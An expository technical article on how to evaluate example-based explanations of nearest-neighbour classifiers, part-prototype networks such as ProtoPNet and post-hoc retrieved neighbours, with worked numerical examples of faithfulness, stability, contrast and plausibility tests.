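# Metrics for evaluating explanations of nearest-neighbour and prototype-based classifiers

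## What example-based explanations claim about a classifier

A classifier is a program that assigns an input, such as a photograph or a loan application, to one of several classes. An example-based explanation justifies a classifier's decision by showing similar cases, which may be earlier loan applicants, whole photographs, or small parts of photographs. This copies a habit of human experts. In *This Looks Like That* (2018), the paper that made this style of explanation popular for neural networks, Chen, Li and colleagues note that radiologists compare a suspected tumour with typical tumour images. Nauta and Seifert list later medical applications to X-rays, mammograms, MRI and CT scans in *The Co-12 Recipe for Evaluating Interpretable Part-Prototype Image Classifiers* (2023).

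An explanation can look right and still misdescribe the decision, so researchers have tried to quantify explanation quality. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 312 conference papers from 2014 to 2020 that introduced an explanation method. One in three evaluated the method with anecdotal evidence alone, usually a few convincing pictures, and one in five ran a user study.

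What a score can establish depends on how the examples relate to the decision, and a picture of two similar birds does not show this relationship. In a k-nearest-neighbour classifier, the examples' labels determine the decision. In a part-prototype network, similarity to stored image parts is one part of the calculation. Post-hoc neighbours play no part in the decision because they are retrieved after the network has made it.

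### Neighbours that make the decision

*k-Nearest Neighbour Classifiers* (Cunningham and Delany, 2020) divides the k-nearest-neighbour method (k-NN) into two stages. The program first measures the distance from the new input to the stored training cases and selects the k nearest. It then determines the class from those k cases, in the simplest version by majority vote. k-NN has almost no training phase because the stored cases are the model.

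Suppose a lender stores past applications as points with two features, and a new application arrives at (1, 1). There are four stored cases: P at (2, 1) was approved, Q at (1, 3) was refused, R at (5, 1) was refused and S at (4, 4) was approved. Their Manhattan distances from the new application, found by adding up the differences on each feature, are 1, 2, 4 and 6. With k = 3, the neighbours are P, Q and R, so the lender refuses the application by two votes to one.

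P, Q and R clearly influenced this outcome. But the lender also chose the distance measure, the feature weights and the rule for counting votes, and the list of neighbours doesn't show any of these. The table shows variations of these choices.

| Rule | Distances to P, Q, R, S | Three nearest | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan distance, majority vote | 1, 2, 4, 6 | P, Q, R | Refuse, 2 to 1 |
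| Euclidean distance, majority vote | 1, 2, 4, 4.24 | P, Q, R | Refuse, 2 to 1 |
| Minkowski distance with exponent 3, majority vote | 1, 2, 4, 3.78 | P, Q, S | Approve, 2 to 1 |
| Manhattan distance, second feature at weight 0.2, majority vote | 1, 0.4, 4, 3.6 | P, Q, S | Approve, 2 to 1 |
| Manhattan distance, each vote divided by distance | 1, 2, 4, 6 | P, Q, R | Approve, 1 to 0.75 |

The positions of R and S come from Cunningham and Delany, who use them to show the effect of the exponent in Minkowski distance. Manhattan distance has exponent 1 and Euclidean distance has exponent 2, and a higher exponent gives more weight to the feature on which two cases differ most. At exponent 3, S becomes nearer than R, which reverses the lender's decision. The last row is a bigger problem for treating the neighbours as a full explanation, because it has the same three neighbours as the first row,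 with the same labels, but the opposite outcome. The neighbours determine the vote only once the lender has fixed the counting rule, and even then they do not show why they count as near.

Barceló, Kozachinskiy and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining k-Nearest Neighbors*, consider the common description of k-NN as "self-interpretable" too simple because a list of neighbours explains a decision only from what they call the data perspective. When each case has hundreds or thousands of features, a person who looks at the neighbours still cannot tell which features matter. The feature perspective concerns how the values in the input affect its class. In their example, a classifier with k = 1 labels a handwritten digit as a 4 because the nearest stored image is a 4. Changing 13 of the digit's 784 pixels is enough to change the label to a 9, and the nearest image alone would not identify those pixels.

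According to *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019), a person cannot work through the vote when k is very large, and can inspect only the procedure itself when the features or distance function are complex. The neighbours are still useful to a developer. *Explaining the Success of Nearest Neighbor Methods in Prediction* (2025) recommends looking at the neighbours of misclassified cases for clues to a better distance function.

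### Prototypes that enter the decision

A part-prototype network replaces whole stored training cases with a smaller set of learned reference points, called prototypes, that each represent part of an object. Chen and colleagues introduced the standard design, ProtoPNet, and tested it on photographs of 200 bird species. ProtoPNet performs its calculation in a fixed order, and at each step the user can see less of it.

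The first component is the encoder, a convolutional network such as VGG or ResNet. It converts a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels into a 7 by 7 grid of vectors, each containing 128, 256 or 512 numbers, depending on the version. Each of these 49 patch vectors corresponds to a region of the photograph, and the space they lie in is called the latent space. The user sees the photograph but not the vectors, which would not help much anyway because their individual numbers do not correspond to named features.

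The prototypes are vectors of the same length. The bird network has ten per species, or 2,000 in total, and computes 98,000 distances for each photograph. Training pulls some patch of every training image towards a prototype of the image's own class and pushes patches away from the prototypes of other classes. A projection step then replaces each prototype with the nearest patch vector from a training image of the same class. A developer can put a picture beside a prototype only after this replacement, because before it the prototype is a point in latent space that may not match part of any real bird.

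The program then converts the distance d between a patch vector and a prototype into a similarity score, log((d² + 1)/(d² + ε)), where ε is a small constant that keeps the score finite at d = 0. With ε = 0.0001 and natural logarithms, an exact match scores 9.21. The score falls to 4.61 at d² = 0.01, 2.40 at 0.1, 0.69 at 1 and about 0.10 at 10. Because the scale is steep close to the prototype and almost flat far away, a score of 8 does not mean "twice as similar" as a score of 4 in any way a viewer could check by eye.

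For each prototype, the program then keeps only the highest of the 49 similarities, which is the prototype's activation. In an example from Chen and colleagues, a photograph of a clay-coloured sparrow produces an activation of 3.954 for a prototype of that species' head and 1.447 for a prototype of a Brewer's sparrow's head. At the value of ε above, these correspond to squared distances of roughly 0.02 and 0.31. Because only the highest similarity counts, a prototype receives the same activation whether it matches one patch or ten patches equally well.

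The last step is a linear layer, which multiplies each activation by a weight for each class and adds up the products for that class. The network predicts the class with the highest total. At the start of training, the weight is 1 between a prototype and its own class and −0.5 between a prototype and any other class. A final round of training pushes the negative weights towards zero, so that the network relies less on reasoning of the form "this is species A because it lacks the marks of species B". Small negative weights can remain, and a display of good matches does not show them.

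Soria, Chihani and colleagues (2025), in *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks*, work through the final steps on a toy network with four patches, five prototypes and two classes of penguin:

| Prototype | Activation | Emperor weight | Royal weight | Points for emperor | Points for royal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emperor beak | 1 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Emperor yellow neck patch | 3 | 10 | 0 | 30 | 0 |
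| Black back and white belly | 1 | 7 | 5 | 7 | 5 |
| Royal beak | 8 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 80 |
| Royal yellow crests | 2 | 0 | 15 | 0 | 30 |
| Total | | | | 47 | 115 |

The network outputs "royal penguin". The user sees a top-k explanation, which shows only the k most activated prototypes. With k = 1, it shows the royal beak, its score of 8 and the place in the photograph where it matched. It omits the emperor's 47 points and the yellow crests, which rank only third by activation but contribute 30 of the winning 115 points because their weight is the largest in the table. Ranking prototypes by activation and ranking them by contribution can give different lists, and a label such as "most important prototypes" doesn't specify which ranking the developer used.

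For a red-bellied woodpecker in the full bird network, Chen and colleagues show the bird's head beside a prototypical head, with a score of 6.499, and its wing beside a prototypical wing, with a score of 4.392. A box marks the matching area in the photograph. To picture a prototype, they enlarge the 7 by 7 map of similarities to the size of the prototype's source image and draw the smallest rectangle around the pixels at or above the 95th percentile. They draw this rectangle afterwards, and it is not an input to the linear layer.

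The number of prototypes shown in an explanation, k, is a convention. *Beyond $L_2$* (Soria, Grastien and colleagues, 2026) reports that k was in practice the number of prototypes positively associated with each class, which developers set before the network processes the image. The paper also describes how later designs changed parts of the similarity calculation. TesNet measures the angle between vectors instead of the distance, and several recent networks treat a prototype as a probability distribution. ProtoPool subtracts the average similarity from the maximum, so a prototype that matches everywhere scores low. Raw activations are therefore a poor basis for comparing explanations across designs, since an activation of 0.9 is close to the ceiling for an angle-based similarity but unremarkable in ProtoPNet.

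### Neighbours that someone retrieves afterwards

Most neural networks store neither neighbours nor prototypes, but a developer can still search the training data for cases that resemble the input and present them beside the prediction. *Twin Systems for DeepCBR* (Keane, Kenny and colleagues, 2021) describes a systematic way to do this, in which a neural network and a case-based module, typically a k-NN, run side by side on the same dataset. The network makes the prediction, and the module supplies similar cases as the explanation, using information extracted from the network to determine which cases count as near. In the paper's example, a network predicts that a farm will yield 23 tons of grass next week, and the explanation is a week two years earlier that had similar weather and fertiliser use and yielded 22.5 tons.

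Deleting the k-NN module would not change any prediction. In this respect the system differs from the lender's classifier, even though the two displays may look identical.

The explanation then depends on what information the developer carries over from the network. Many methods compare the outputs of the network's internal units. Keane and colleagues prefer feature contributions, which multiply each output by its connection weight to the predicted class. The two can select different training cases. Suppose an input produces outputs of 5 and 1 in two units whose weights to the predicted class are 0.1 and 3. Training case U has outputs of 5 and 3, and training case V has 1 and 1. By raw outputs, U is nearer, at a distance of 2 against 4. The contributions are 0.5 and 3 for the input, 0.5 and 9 for U, and 0.1 and 3 for V, so by contributions V is nearer, at 0.4 against 6. The first unit dominates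 the search on raw outputs because its output varies a good deal, even though it hardly affects the prediction.

Keane and colleagues argue that neighbours found using contributions tend to share the predicted class and the features that mattered for it, and that the k-NN module then matches the network's predictions more closely. That is a reason to expect a closer link between the neighbours and the decision, but the neighbours still don't cause it. Chen and colleagues make a similar point when they contrast ProtoPNet with prototypes extracted from an already trained network. They say that because such prototypes take no part in the computation, explanations built on them "are not always faithful to the classification decisions".

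### Four claims in one display

The explanation "This bird is a woodpecker because it looks like these woodpeckers" makes several claims, and how well justified each one is depends on the kind of classifier.

| Claim | k-NN classifier | Part-prototype network | Post-hoc neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| These examples were the most similar | True under the chosen distance | True in latent space | True under a distance chosen for the search |
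| They are enough for the decision | True with all k labels and the voting rule | Not guaranteed for a top-k display | Not guaranteed |
| This image region is what matched | Usually not part of the display | Depends on the method of drawing the region | Depends on the method, if the display has a region |
| This class won over that one | Readable from the vote | Readable only with the rival's score | Not readable from neighbours of one class |

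The claim that the listed examples are the most similar to the input is nearly always true under some distance measure, so it tells the reader little. A useful test for post-hoc neighbours is whether the list would change if the network had learned something different. A search on raw pixels fails this test because it would return the same photographs for every network, trained or untrained, and so could hardly explain any network's predictions.

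The claim that the examples are enough can be made precise. Barceló and colleagues call a set of input features a sufficient reason if every input that agrees on those features receives the same class. Soria and colleagues apply this idea to prototypes. The top-1 penguin explanation lists the royal beak with an activation of 8 and implies that no other prototype exceeds 8. It is sufficient only if every image that meets those conditions is classified as a royal penguin, which is often not the case. Sufficiency is simpler for k-NN, because two inputs with the same k neighbours get the same majority vote.

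Pixels outside a highlighted box can also contribute to the activation, because the encoder works on the whole photograph and the box comes from stretching a coarse grid.

People who ask why a bird was classified as a royal penguin often want to know why it was not classified as an emperor. The royal beak is part of the answer. They also need to see the strongest evidence for emperor, here the yellow neck patch with its 30 points, and that it fell short. In the lender's case, the two refusals and the one approval already provide this information.

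### Correctness, stability, contrast and plausibility

Nauta and colleagues sorted the criteria in the literature into twelve properties, called "Co-12" because each name begins with "Co". The properties are grouped under content, presentation and the user. Four of them matter most for example-based explanations, and three of those four go by several names.

Correctness, which many papers call faithfulness, is the degree to which an explanation is truthful about the model. It depends on how well the explanation matches the computation the model performed, regardless of whether the prediction was accurate, so a correct explanation of a poor decision shows the poor grounds for it. Nauta and colleagues distinguish correctness, "nothing but the truth", from completeness, "the whole truth". Whether the examples shown are enough is closer to a question of completeness.

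Stability, also called continuity, means that similar inputs have similar explanations. It applies only to small input changes that leave the model's response nearly identical. If a small change flips the decision, a large change in the explanation may be correct.

Contrast, also called contrastivity, is the degree to which an explanation distinguishes the actual outcome from some other outcome. It covers "why not?" and "what if?" questions, as well as the more mechanical requirement that inputs from different populations should have different explanations. An explanation that shows the same three birds for every species neither answers those questions nor meets that requirement.

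Plausibility, which Nauta and colleagues call coherence, is agreement with what people already know and believe. An explanation can be very plausible for reasons unrelated to the classifier. Nauta and colleagues cite a finding that some saliency maps, which highlight the pixels said to matter for a decision, look much like the output of a simple edge detector, which does not use the classifier at all. A viewer recognises the outline of the object and takes it for the reason behind the decision.

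*Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025), a review of 362 sources on explanation metrics, describes why a viewer can't tell whether an explanation is correct just by looking at it. When a highlighted region seems wrong, either the model used bad evidence or the explanation method misreported good evidence. When the region seems right, the model and method may both be sound, or their errors may cancel out. Of the four combinations, only the one in which both are sound leads a viewer who trusts appearances to a correct conclusion. For example, early part-prototype networks tended to learn prototypes of the background, according to *This looks like what?* (Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field. A patch of foliage is an implausible reason to call something a warbler, but if the network relied on foliage, that is the correct patch to show. Showing a wing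 instead would make the explanation more plausible but less correct.

### The argument that prototype networks are correct by design

Some researchers hold that correctness needs no measurement in a part-prototype network. Nauta and Seifert argue that a post-hoc explanation method e is separate from the model f and may misdescribe it. In a part-prototype network, the similarities and weights that make up the explanation also produce the class score, so e(x) = f(x), and the correctness of the reasoning process follows from the design. Chen and colleagues had made the same point less formally, stressing that ProtoPNet's explanations take part in the classification.

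Nauta and Seifert make an exception for the conversion of a latent vector into a visible image patch, which carries no such guarantee, and they recommend testing it. One test uses synthetic images whose decisive feature the experimenter already knows, and near-perfect accuracy shows that the model has found it. Another removes image patches in order of their supposed importance and measures how far the score falls. Nauta and Seifert also concede that these networks "intentionally abstract away" the encoder's calculations. In *From Confusion to Clarity*, by contrast, Monke, Fresz and colleagues (2025) treat completeness of reasoning as met for built-in prototype models, on the ground that the explanation is equivalent to the model itself.

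The disagreement depends on what "the explanation" means. If it means the full list of activations with their weights (2,000 activations in the bird network), the argument is sound for everything that happens after the encoder, because the list determines the class score exactly. But users see only perhaps ten prototypes, shown as pictures with boxes. Soria and colleagues criticise this reduced display, which can mislead by leaving out relevant prototypes even when every number on it is accurate.

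A second criticism concerns the word "similar". Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, argue that a person can follow ProtoPNet's reasoning only if the network rates two patches as similar exactly when a human would. Nothing in the design guarantees this in either direction. Closeness in latent space depends on the encoder, which the explanation omits. Even when the network and a human both match two patches, they may do so on different grounds. Elhadri and colleagues observe that a match does not specify whether shape, colour or texture produced it. *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) addresses this ambiguity with a further method that explains the prototypes ProtoPNet has learned.

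The argument from design rules out one serious failure, which is presenting an example that had no role in the decision. Post-hoc neighbours can fail in this way. The argument does not cover the picture used to show the example, the choice of what to leave out, or how the encoder measures similarity. A correctness score for a part-prototype network is informative to the extent that it tests one of these three things.

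### Three choices inside a faithfulness score

Even with the target settled, two reasonable scores can disagree about the same explanation. To help locate the disagreement, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, rewrite eight published criteria in a common form with three components. The evaluator chooses the comparisons, which are the altered inputs on which to run the model, and an assessment, which defines what model response counts in the explanation's favour. The third component, aggregation, is the rule that combines many assessments into one number, usually an average.

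Two of the eight criteria show how much depends on this. Both start from the features that an explanation names as important. Comprehensiveness deletes those features and scores the explanation higher when the model's score drops a lot. The sufficiency criterion keeps only those features and scores the explanation higher when the drop is small. This criterion measures a change in score on one altered input, whereas sufficiency in the stricter sense concerns every input that fits the explanation. Both criteria appear to test whether the features matter.

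In an invented example, a classifier gives an intact photograph of a car a score of 0.90 for the correct model. One explanation highlights a single tyre, and another highlights the grille. The score is 0.70 with only the tyre visible and 0.60 with only the grille visible, so the tyre explanation does better on sufficiency. Masking the tyre leaves the score at 0.90, because another tyre activates the same prototype. Masking the grille lowers it to 0.72, so the grille explanation does better on comprehensiveness. Nauta and Seifert warn that a tyre prototype will still respond when only one of four tyres is masked, and they advise removing every patch sufficiently similar to the prototype. In the terms of Shanklin and colleagues, that advice changes the comparisons but not the assessment.

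Shanklin and colleagues prove that such reversals are possible between each pair of three well-known criteria. They attribute the reversals to the requirement that an explanation be accurate about the model, which leaves open which claim has to be accurate. A highlighted feature may mean "the decision depends on this" or "this would have been enough", and the two criteria test one reading each. The setting must then justify the choice between them. Their example is the notice that a US lender must send after refusing credit. The rules require the principal reasons for the refusal, which supports some choices of comparison and assessment but leaves others unresolved.

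Their analysis covers feature attributions, which assign importance to parts of an input, and selected sets of input features. It does not cover examples or tests that alter the model, such as retraining. Applying it to prototypes is therefore an extension, though judging by the penguin network, it seems a natural one. Suppose the explanation is the royal beak alone. An evaluator who sets the four other activations to zero finds that royal wins by 80 points to 0. An evaluator who lets them take any value up to 8, which the explanation permits, finds cases where emperor wins. The evaluators' results differ because they used different comparisons. Aggregation also matters, because the average over all permitted cases might still favour royal even though the worst case does not. A claim that the examples are enough for the decision is about the worst case.

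Existing software sets many of these choices for the evaluator. Monke and colleagues built ProtoScore, a toolkit mainly for time-series data. It rates a trained model's prototypes in latent space from 0 to 1 on seven of the Co-12 properties and two added criteria, then averages the scores into a total. For image classifiers, Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller (2025) released QuanProto in *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks*. QuanProto is an open-source library of 22 metrics, 13 of them new, which they applied to ProtoPNet, ProtoPool and PIPNet.

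## Testing whether retrieved neighbours depend on the model

Anyone who shows post-hoc neighbours has to establish that the neighbours depend on the model. In *Evaluation of Similarity-Based Explanations*, Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues (2020) adapted a test from work on saliency maps and added two simpler checks on the neighbours' labels. They applied all three to fourteen similarity measures. Gradient cosine performed best, but much of its score comes from the way its formula uses labels.

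### Choosing what to compare

A relevance measure R(z, z′) assigns a number to a pair of cases, each consisting of an input and a label. For a new input, the label is the model's prediction. The explanation shows the training case, or the k training cases, with the highest R.

The developer has to choose how to represent the input and how to compare two representations. The representation may be the raw input x, the output h of the network's last hidden layer, or the outputs of all hidden layers joined into one vector. Euclidean distance is the usual measure in k-NN. Cosine similarity depends only on the angle between the two vectors, while the dot product also depends on their lengths.

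The length of a training case's output vector can change which neighbour a search returns. Suppose a new input has last-layer outputs of (1, 1), training case A has (1, 1) and training case B has (10, −5). A matches the input exactly, but the dot product is 2 for A and 5 for B, so a dot-product search returns B. Cosine similarity is 1 for A and 0.32 for B, so a cosine search returns A.

Gradient-based measures compare how two cases affect training. The gradient of the loss for a case describes how the loss would change with a small change in each of the network's weights. Gradient cosine is the cosine of the angle between two gradients, and the gradient dot product is the same measure without normalisation for their lengths. An influence function estimates how much removing one training case and retraining the network would raise the loss on the new input. It avoids the retraining by combining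 the gradients for the two cases with the inverse of a matrix that describes the curvature of the training loss.

### Randomised weights, matching classes and matching subclasses

The model randomisation test compares a trained network with a network of the same design that has random weights. The evaluator uses the measure being tested to score every training case against a test input under each network, then computes the Spearman rank correlation between the two sets of scores. With N training cases and no ties, the correlation is 1 − 6Σd²/(N(N² − 1)), where d is the difference between a case's two ranks. If the trained network ranks five cases 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and the random network ranks them 3, 1, 5, 2, 4, the squared differences add up to 14 and the correlation is 0.3. A correlation of 1 means training made no difference to the ranking. A measure passes if the correlation is close to zero.

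The identical class test needs only the trained model. For each test input, the evaluator retrieves the most relevant training case and checks whether that case's label matches the model's prediction. The score is the share of test inputs with a match.

In the identical subclass test, the evaluator randomly merges the original classes into two classes, A and B, and trains a model to separate only those two. Among correctly classified inputs, the evaluator then counts how often the most relevant training case comes from the same original class as the input. If cats and frogs both belong to A, using a frog to explain why a cat was placed in A counts as a failure.

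Only the randomisation test concerns correctness, and passing it is a minimum requirement. Hanawa and colleagues present the class and subclass tests as minimum requirements for plausibility. They cite evidence that people stop relying on an algorithm after seeing it make errors, and an explanation such as "this is a cat because it resembles this dog" looks like an error even if the prediction is right. The explanation may still be correct, since a photograph of a dog can influence how a network classifies a cat.

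The experiments used two image, two text and two tabular datasets, with logistic regression and neural networks as the models. Each run sampled 500 test inputs, and the researchers repeated every test ten times. The table gives average success rates for nine of the fourteen measures.

| Relevance measure | Model randomisation | Identical class | Identical subclass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw input, Euclidean | Failed | 0.615 | 0.644 |
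| Raw input, cosine | Failed | 0.669 | 0.621 |
| Last layer, Euclidean | Passed | 0.880 | 0.631 |
| Last layer, cosine | Passed | 0.888 | 0.636 |
| Last layer, dot product | Failed | 0.579 | 0.284 |
| All layers, cosine | Failed | 0.871 | 0.738 |
| Influence function | Passed | 0.372 | 0.309 |
| Gradient dot product | Passed | 0.701 | 0.403 |
| Gradient cosine | Passed | 0.996 | 0.753 |

Influence functions pass the randomisation test but do badly on both label tests. Their class score was 0.10 for a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten classes, which is no better than random selection. Hanawa and colleagues traced this to vector length, as in case B above. A few unusual training images had very long gradients, so the search returned them repeatedly for inputs of every class. Replacing the dot product with cosine similarity raised the class score from 0.29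 to 0.99 for a network that classifies questions, but only from 0.10 to 0.12 for the CIFAR-10 network, so length was not the only problem there.

Last-layer cosine passes the randomisation test less clearly than it appears to in the table. The researchers failed any measure whose correlation exceeded 0.7 on at least one dataset. Last-layer cosine had a correlation of 0.04 for the small CIFAR-10 network, 0.24 for handwritten digits and 0.60 for Segment, one of the tabular datasets, so it would have failed with a limit of 0.5. All-layer cosine failed with 0.78 on the digits, although it reached only 0.09 for the same CIFAR-10 network. An evaluator is better off computing the correlation for the model in question than relying on a published pass. Even then, the correlation covers the ranking of all training cases, often thousands. The user sees only the top few, and two rankings that are almost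 unrelated overall can still have the same nearest neighbour.

A search on raw inputs ignores the model, yet on the subclass test it did about as well as a search on the last layer, averaging 0.644 against 0.636. The last-layer average leaves out logistic regression, which has no hidden layer. On the seven neural networks alone, raw-input cosine averages about 0.64 and last-layer cosine about 0.63. One text example shows how this happens. The network had classified a headline about John Kerry's lead in a California poll as world news. For that headline, gradient cosine retrieved one about a poll that put George Bush ahead of Kerry, and raw-input cosine found the same one from the shared words. Last-layer cosine returned a story about a hurricane near Florida, filed under science and technology.

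A low subclass score can also come from a flaw in the test. For MobileNetV2, a larger network, last-layer cosine on CIFAR-10 scored 1.00 on class but only 0.32 on subclass. Training a network to separate A from B does little to make its last layer distinguish cats from frogs. If that layer has merged them, a frog is a correct example for a cat, but returning it lowers the measure's score. Hanawa and colleagues checked that their models capture subclasses, but they examined all hidden layers together, so it is uncertain whether the last layer does.

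### Why gradient cosine almost always matches the label

The near-perfect class score of gradient cosine follows largely from its formula, and the last layer is enough to show why. Let p be the vector of class probabilities that the network computes from h, and let y be a vector with 1 in the position of the label and 0 elsewhere. With the usual cross-entropy loss, the gradient for the last layer's weights is (p − y)hᵀ, a matrix that contains every entry of p − y multiplied by every entry of h. The dot product of two such matrices splits into two dot products, and so do their lengths. The score is therefore

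cos(p − y, p′ − y′) × cos(h, h′).

Hanawa and colleagues derive this for logistic regression, where the raw input x takes the place of h.

With two classes, the first factor depends only on the labels. If the label is class 1, then p − y = (1 − p₁)(−1, 1), where p₁ is the probability of class 1. If the label is class 2, then p − y = p₁(1, −1). These vectors point in the same direction for equal labels and in opposite directions for different labels, so the factor is +1 or −1 however confident the model was.

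In many networks, last-layer outputs are never negative, so cos(h, h′) is never negative either. Training cases with the predicted label therefore score zero or more, and all others score zero or less. The nearest neighbour then passes the class test almost regardless of what h contains. An explainer that ignored the input and returned a stock example of the predicted class would also pass.

With three or more classes the effect is weaker but still strong. Suppose the model gives a new input probabilities of (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and predicts class 1, so that p − y = (−0.3, 0.2, 0.1). The first factor is 0.89 for a class 1 training case with probabilities (0.6, 0.1, 0.3), and −0.79 for a class 2 training case with probabilities (0.2, 0.7, 0.1). Even if the class 1 case hardly resembles the input, with cos(h, h′) = 0.3, and the class 2 case is nearly identical to it, with cos(h, h′) = 0.95, the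 scores are 0.27 and −0.75. The first factor is never negative when the labels are equal, but it can be positive when they differ if the model leans towards the same third class in both cases. Gradient cosine therefore passes almost by construction, but not always.

The results for logistic regression on CIFAR-10 support this. The model's accuracy was only 35%, and raw-pixel cosine scored 0.26 on the class test. Gradient cosine, which for this model is raw-pixel cosine multiplied by the label factor (apart from a small bias term), scored 1.00.

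The label factor also helps on the subclass test, because it removes every candidate from the wrong large class. For two-class logistic regression on news headlines, raw-input cosine scored 0.53 and gradient cosine scored 0.72. Under the formula, the two measures differ mainly in the label filter. But the label factor alone scored only about chance on subclasses, so the other factor also contributes.

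The same formula exposes a weakness in the randomisation test. In a two-class linear model, cos(x, x′) does not depend on the model's weights, so the model affects the ranking only through the predicted label. If the random model predicts the same label as the trained one, the two rankings are identical and the correlation is 1. If it predicts the other label, every score changes sign and the correlation is −1. If the two models agree on half the inputs, the average correlation is zero and the method passes. An evaluator who kept the original label fixed would get a correlation of 1 for every input, which is a clear failure. Reporting the distribution of correlations across inputs, and not only the average, would reveal this problem.

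*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) covers methods that score input features, but its point about randomisation checks applies here too. It treats them as necessary but not sufficient, since a method can pass and still be uninformative. It also describes a companion check, in which the evaluator trains a second model on shuffled labels and sees whether the explanation changes.

### Nearest-neighbour stand-ins for a network

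An older way to justify post-hoc neighbours is to build a nearest-neighbour classifier on information from the network and show that the two classifiers agree. Keane and Kenny (2019), in *How Case-Based Reasoning Explains Neural Networks*, date the first true twin systems to 1999. They identified 34 papers describing 21 distinct systems from 1,102 search results. A South Korean group had already compared several ways of weighting features in the neighbour search by their importance to the network. In one of them, the developer sets an input feature to zero, measures how much the network's prediction changes, and uses the average change over the training set as that feature's weight in the k-NN distance.

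Kenny and Keane (2019), in *Twin-Systems to Explain Artificial Neural Networks Using Case-Based Reasoning*, tested such weightings by checking whether the nearest cases matched the network's predictions. The best was their own method, COLE, which uses feature contributions. Keane and colleagues later took this closer match as credible evidence that the k-NN module had abstracted the network's decision-making.

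Agreement alone is not enough to support that inference. With k = 1, the k-NN module predicts the label of the nearest training case, so its rate of agreement with the network equals the identical class score. Fidelity is similar, but it uses the label that the model predicts for the neighbour instead of the recorded one. The two labels differ when the model misclassifies a training case. Feature contributions also depend on the weights to the predicted class, so some of the agreement may come from the label, as it does with gradient cosine.

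*Deep k-Nearest Neighbors* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2018) retrieves the k nearest training cases at every layer of the network, including the output, and collects their labels. For each candidate class, it counts the neighbours with a different label across all layers. The total is the class's nonconformity. The class's support is the share of held-out calibration cases with an equal or higher nonconformity, and the method predicts the class with the most support.

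Suppose a network has three layers, k = 5, and the neighbours retrieved at the three layers include four, five and three images of the digit 4, while the rest show a 9. The nonconformity is 3 for a 4 and 12 for a 9. If 600 of 750 calibration cases have a nonconformity of at least 3, and 15 have a nonconformity of at least 12, the support is 0.80 for a 4 and 0.02 for a 9. The program outputs a 4 with a credibility of 0.80, the support for the winning class, and a confidence of 0.98, which is 1 minus the support for the runner-up.

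Low credibility is a useful warning that the training data offer little support for a prediction. Papernot and McDaniel found that credibility averaged below 10% on distorted images and images from unfamiliar classes, while the original networks gave confidences of 20% to 50%. The neighbours also determine this combined classifier's output, so they are a post-hoc explanation only when a developer shows them beside the original network's prediction.

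The network and the combined classifier had similar accuracy, at 99.2% and 99.1% on handwritten digits, 90.6% and 90.9% on house numbers, and 93.4% and 93.6% on traffic signs. Similar accuracy does not guarantee agreement on individual inputs. On house numbers, the two could disagree on between 0.3% and 18.5% of images, depending on how much their errors overlap.

### Equal labels without equal reasons

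A k-NN stand-in can agree with a network on every test example and still rely on different features. For example, a network might have two last-layer features, bill shape (from 0 to 3) and water in the background (from 0 to 1), but use only the water to separate ducks from thrushes. The stand-in measures Euclidean distance on both features, so its neighbours depend mostly on bill shape, which has the larger range. If every duck in the test set is at (3, 1) and every thrush is at (0, 0), the two classifiers agree on every photograph. But they disagree on a duck in a wood, at (3, 0). The network labels it a thrush because there is no water, while the stand-in labels it a duck because the nearest duck is at distance 1 and the nearest thrush is at distance 3.

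Feature contributions would fix this particular case, but they would not detect a similar mismatch in earlier layers.

Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025) found evidence of such a gap in practice. In *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints*, they trained stand-in models for a network that distinguishes cats from dogs, and used each stand-in to estimate how much each training image influenced the network's predictions. They trained some stand-ins on the data alone and others by distillation, in which the stand-in also learns to copy the original network's output probabilities.

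To score the estimates, the evaluator trains a model of the original design on each of 50 random subsets of the data and records each model's output on a test image. The evaluator also adds up the estimated importance of the images in each subset. The linear datamodeling score (LDS) is the Spearman correlation between the outputs and these sums.

| Stand-in for a ResNet-9 network | LDS, trained on the data alone | LDS, trained by distillation |
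|---|---|---|
| Same design | 0.3235 | 0.3316 |
| Very small network of a similar design | 0.2118 | 0.2077 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.0994 | 0.1050 |
| Logistic regression | 0.0541 | 0.0541 |

The distilled stand-ins had output probabilities closer to the original's, but the scores barely changed. Zhang and colleagues conclude that, for models with different structures, more similar outputs do not necessarily improve attribution. This weakens the argument from agreement in twin systems, although their experiment used a gradient-based method and did not test a k-NN twin.

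Matching a network's predictions is also different from predicting real outcomes accurately. In *Faithful to What?* (2025), a linear model standing in for a neural network closely matched its predictions of medical insurance costs, with a score of 0.9186, but did worse on the actual costs.

A newer approach avoids the approximation by starting from the nearest-neighbour classifier. *Fast and Accurate Explanations of Distance-Based Classifiers by Uncovering Latent Explanatory Structures* (2025) rewrites a two-class k-NN classifier as a three-layer neural network with the same decision boundary. For k = 3, the input is classified as positive exactly when its second-nearest positive case is closer than its second-nearest negative case, which a network can compute. Because the two forms agree on every input by construction, methods designed for neural networks can be used to explain the k-NN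 decision. A developer who needs neighbours that are correct by design could use k-NN for the decision and this network for the explanation.

### Planting a reason and retraining without a case

If evaluators already know one reason for a prediction, they can check whether the neighbours reveal it. In *DualView*, Yolcu, Wiegand and colleagues (2024) add a fixed mark to some training images of one class and train a network on the altered data. They then discard the test images of that class and add the mark to all the others. The network now assigns some of these images to the marked class, which indicates that it is using the mark. For those images, the training image ranked most relevant should carry the mark. In their experiments, random selection would succeed 3% of the time.

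This test is a better guide to correctness than the identical class test, because an unmarked image from the predicted class fails it. But if the mark is large enough, a raw-pixel search may find marked images without using the network, so the evaluator should run that search as a comparison. If the mark rarely changes the network's predictions, there will also be few test images to score.

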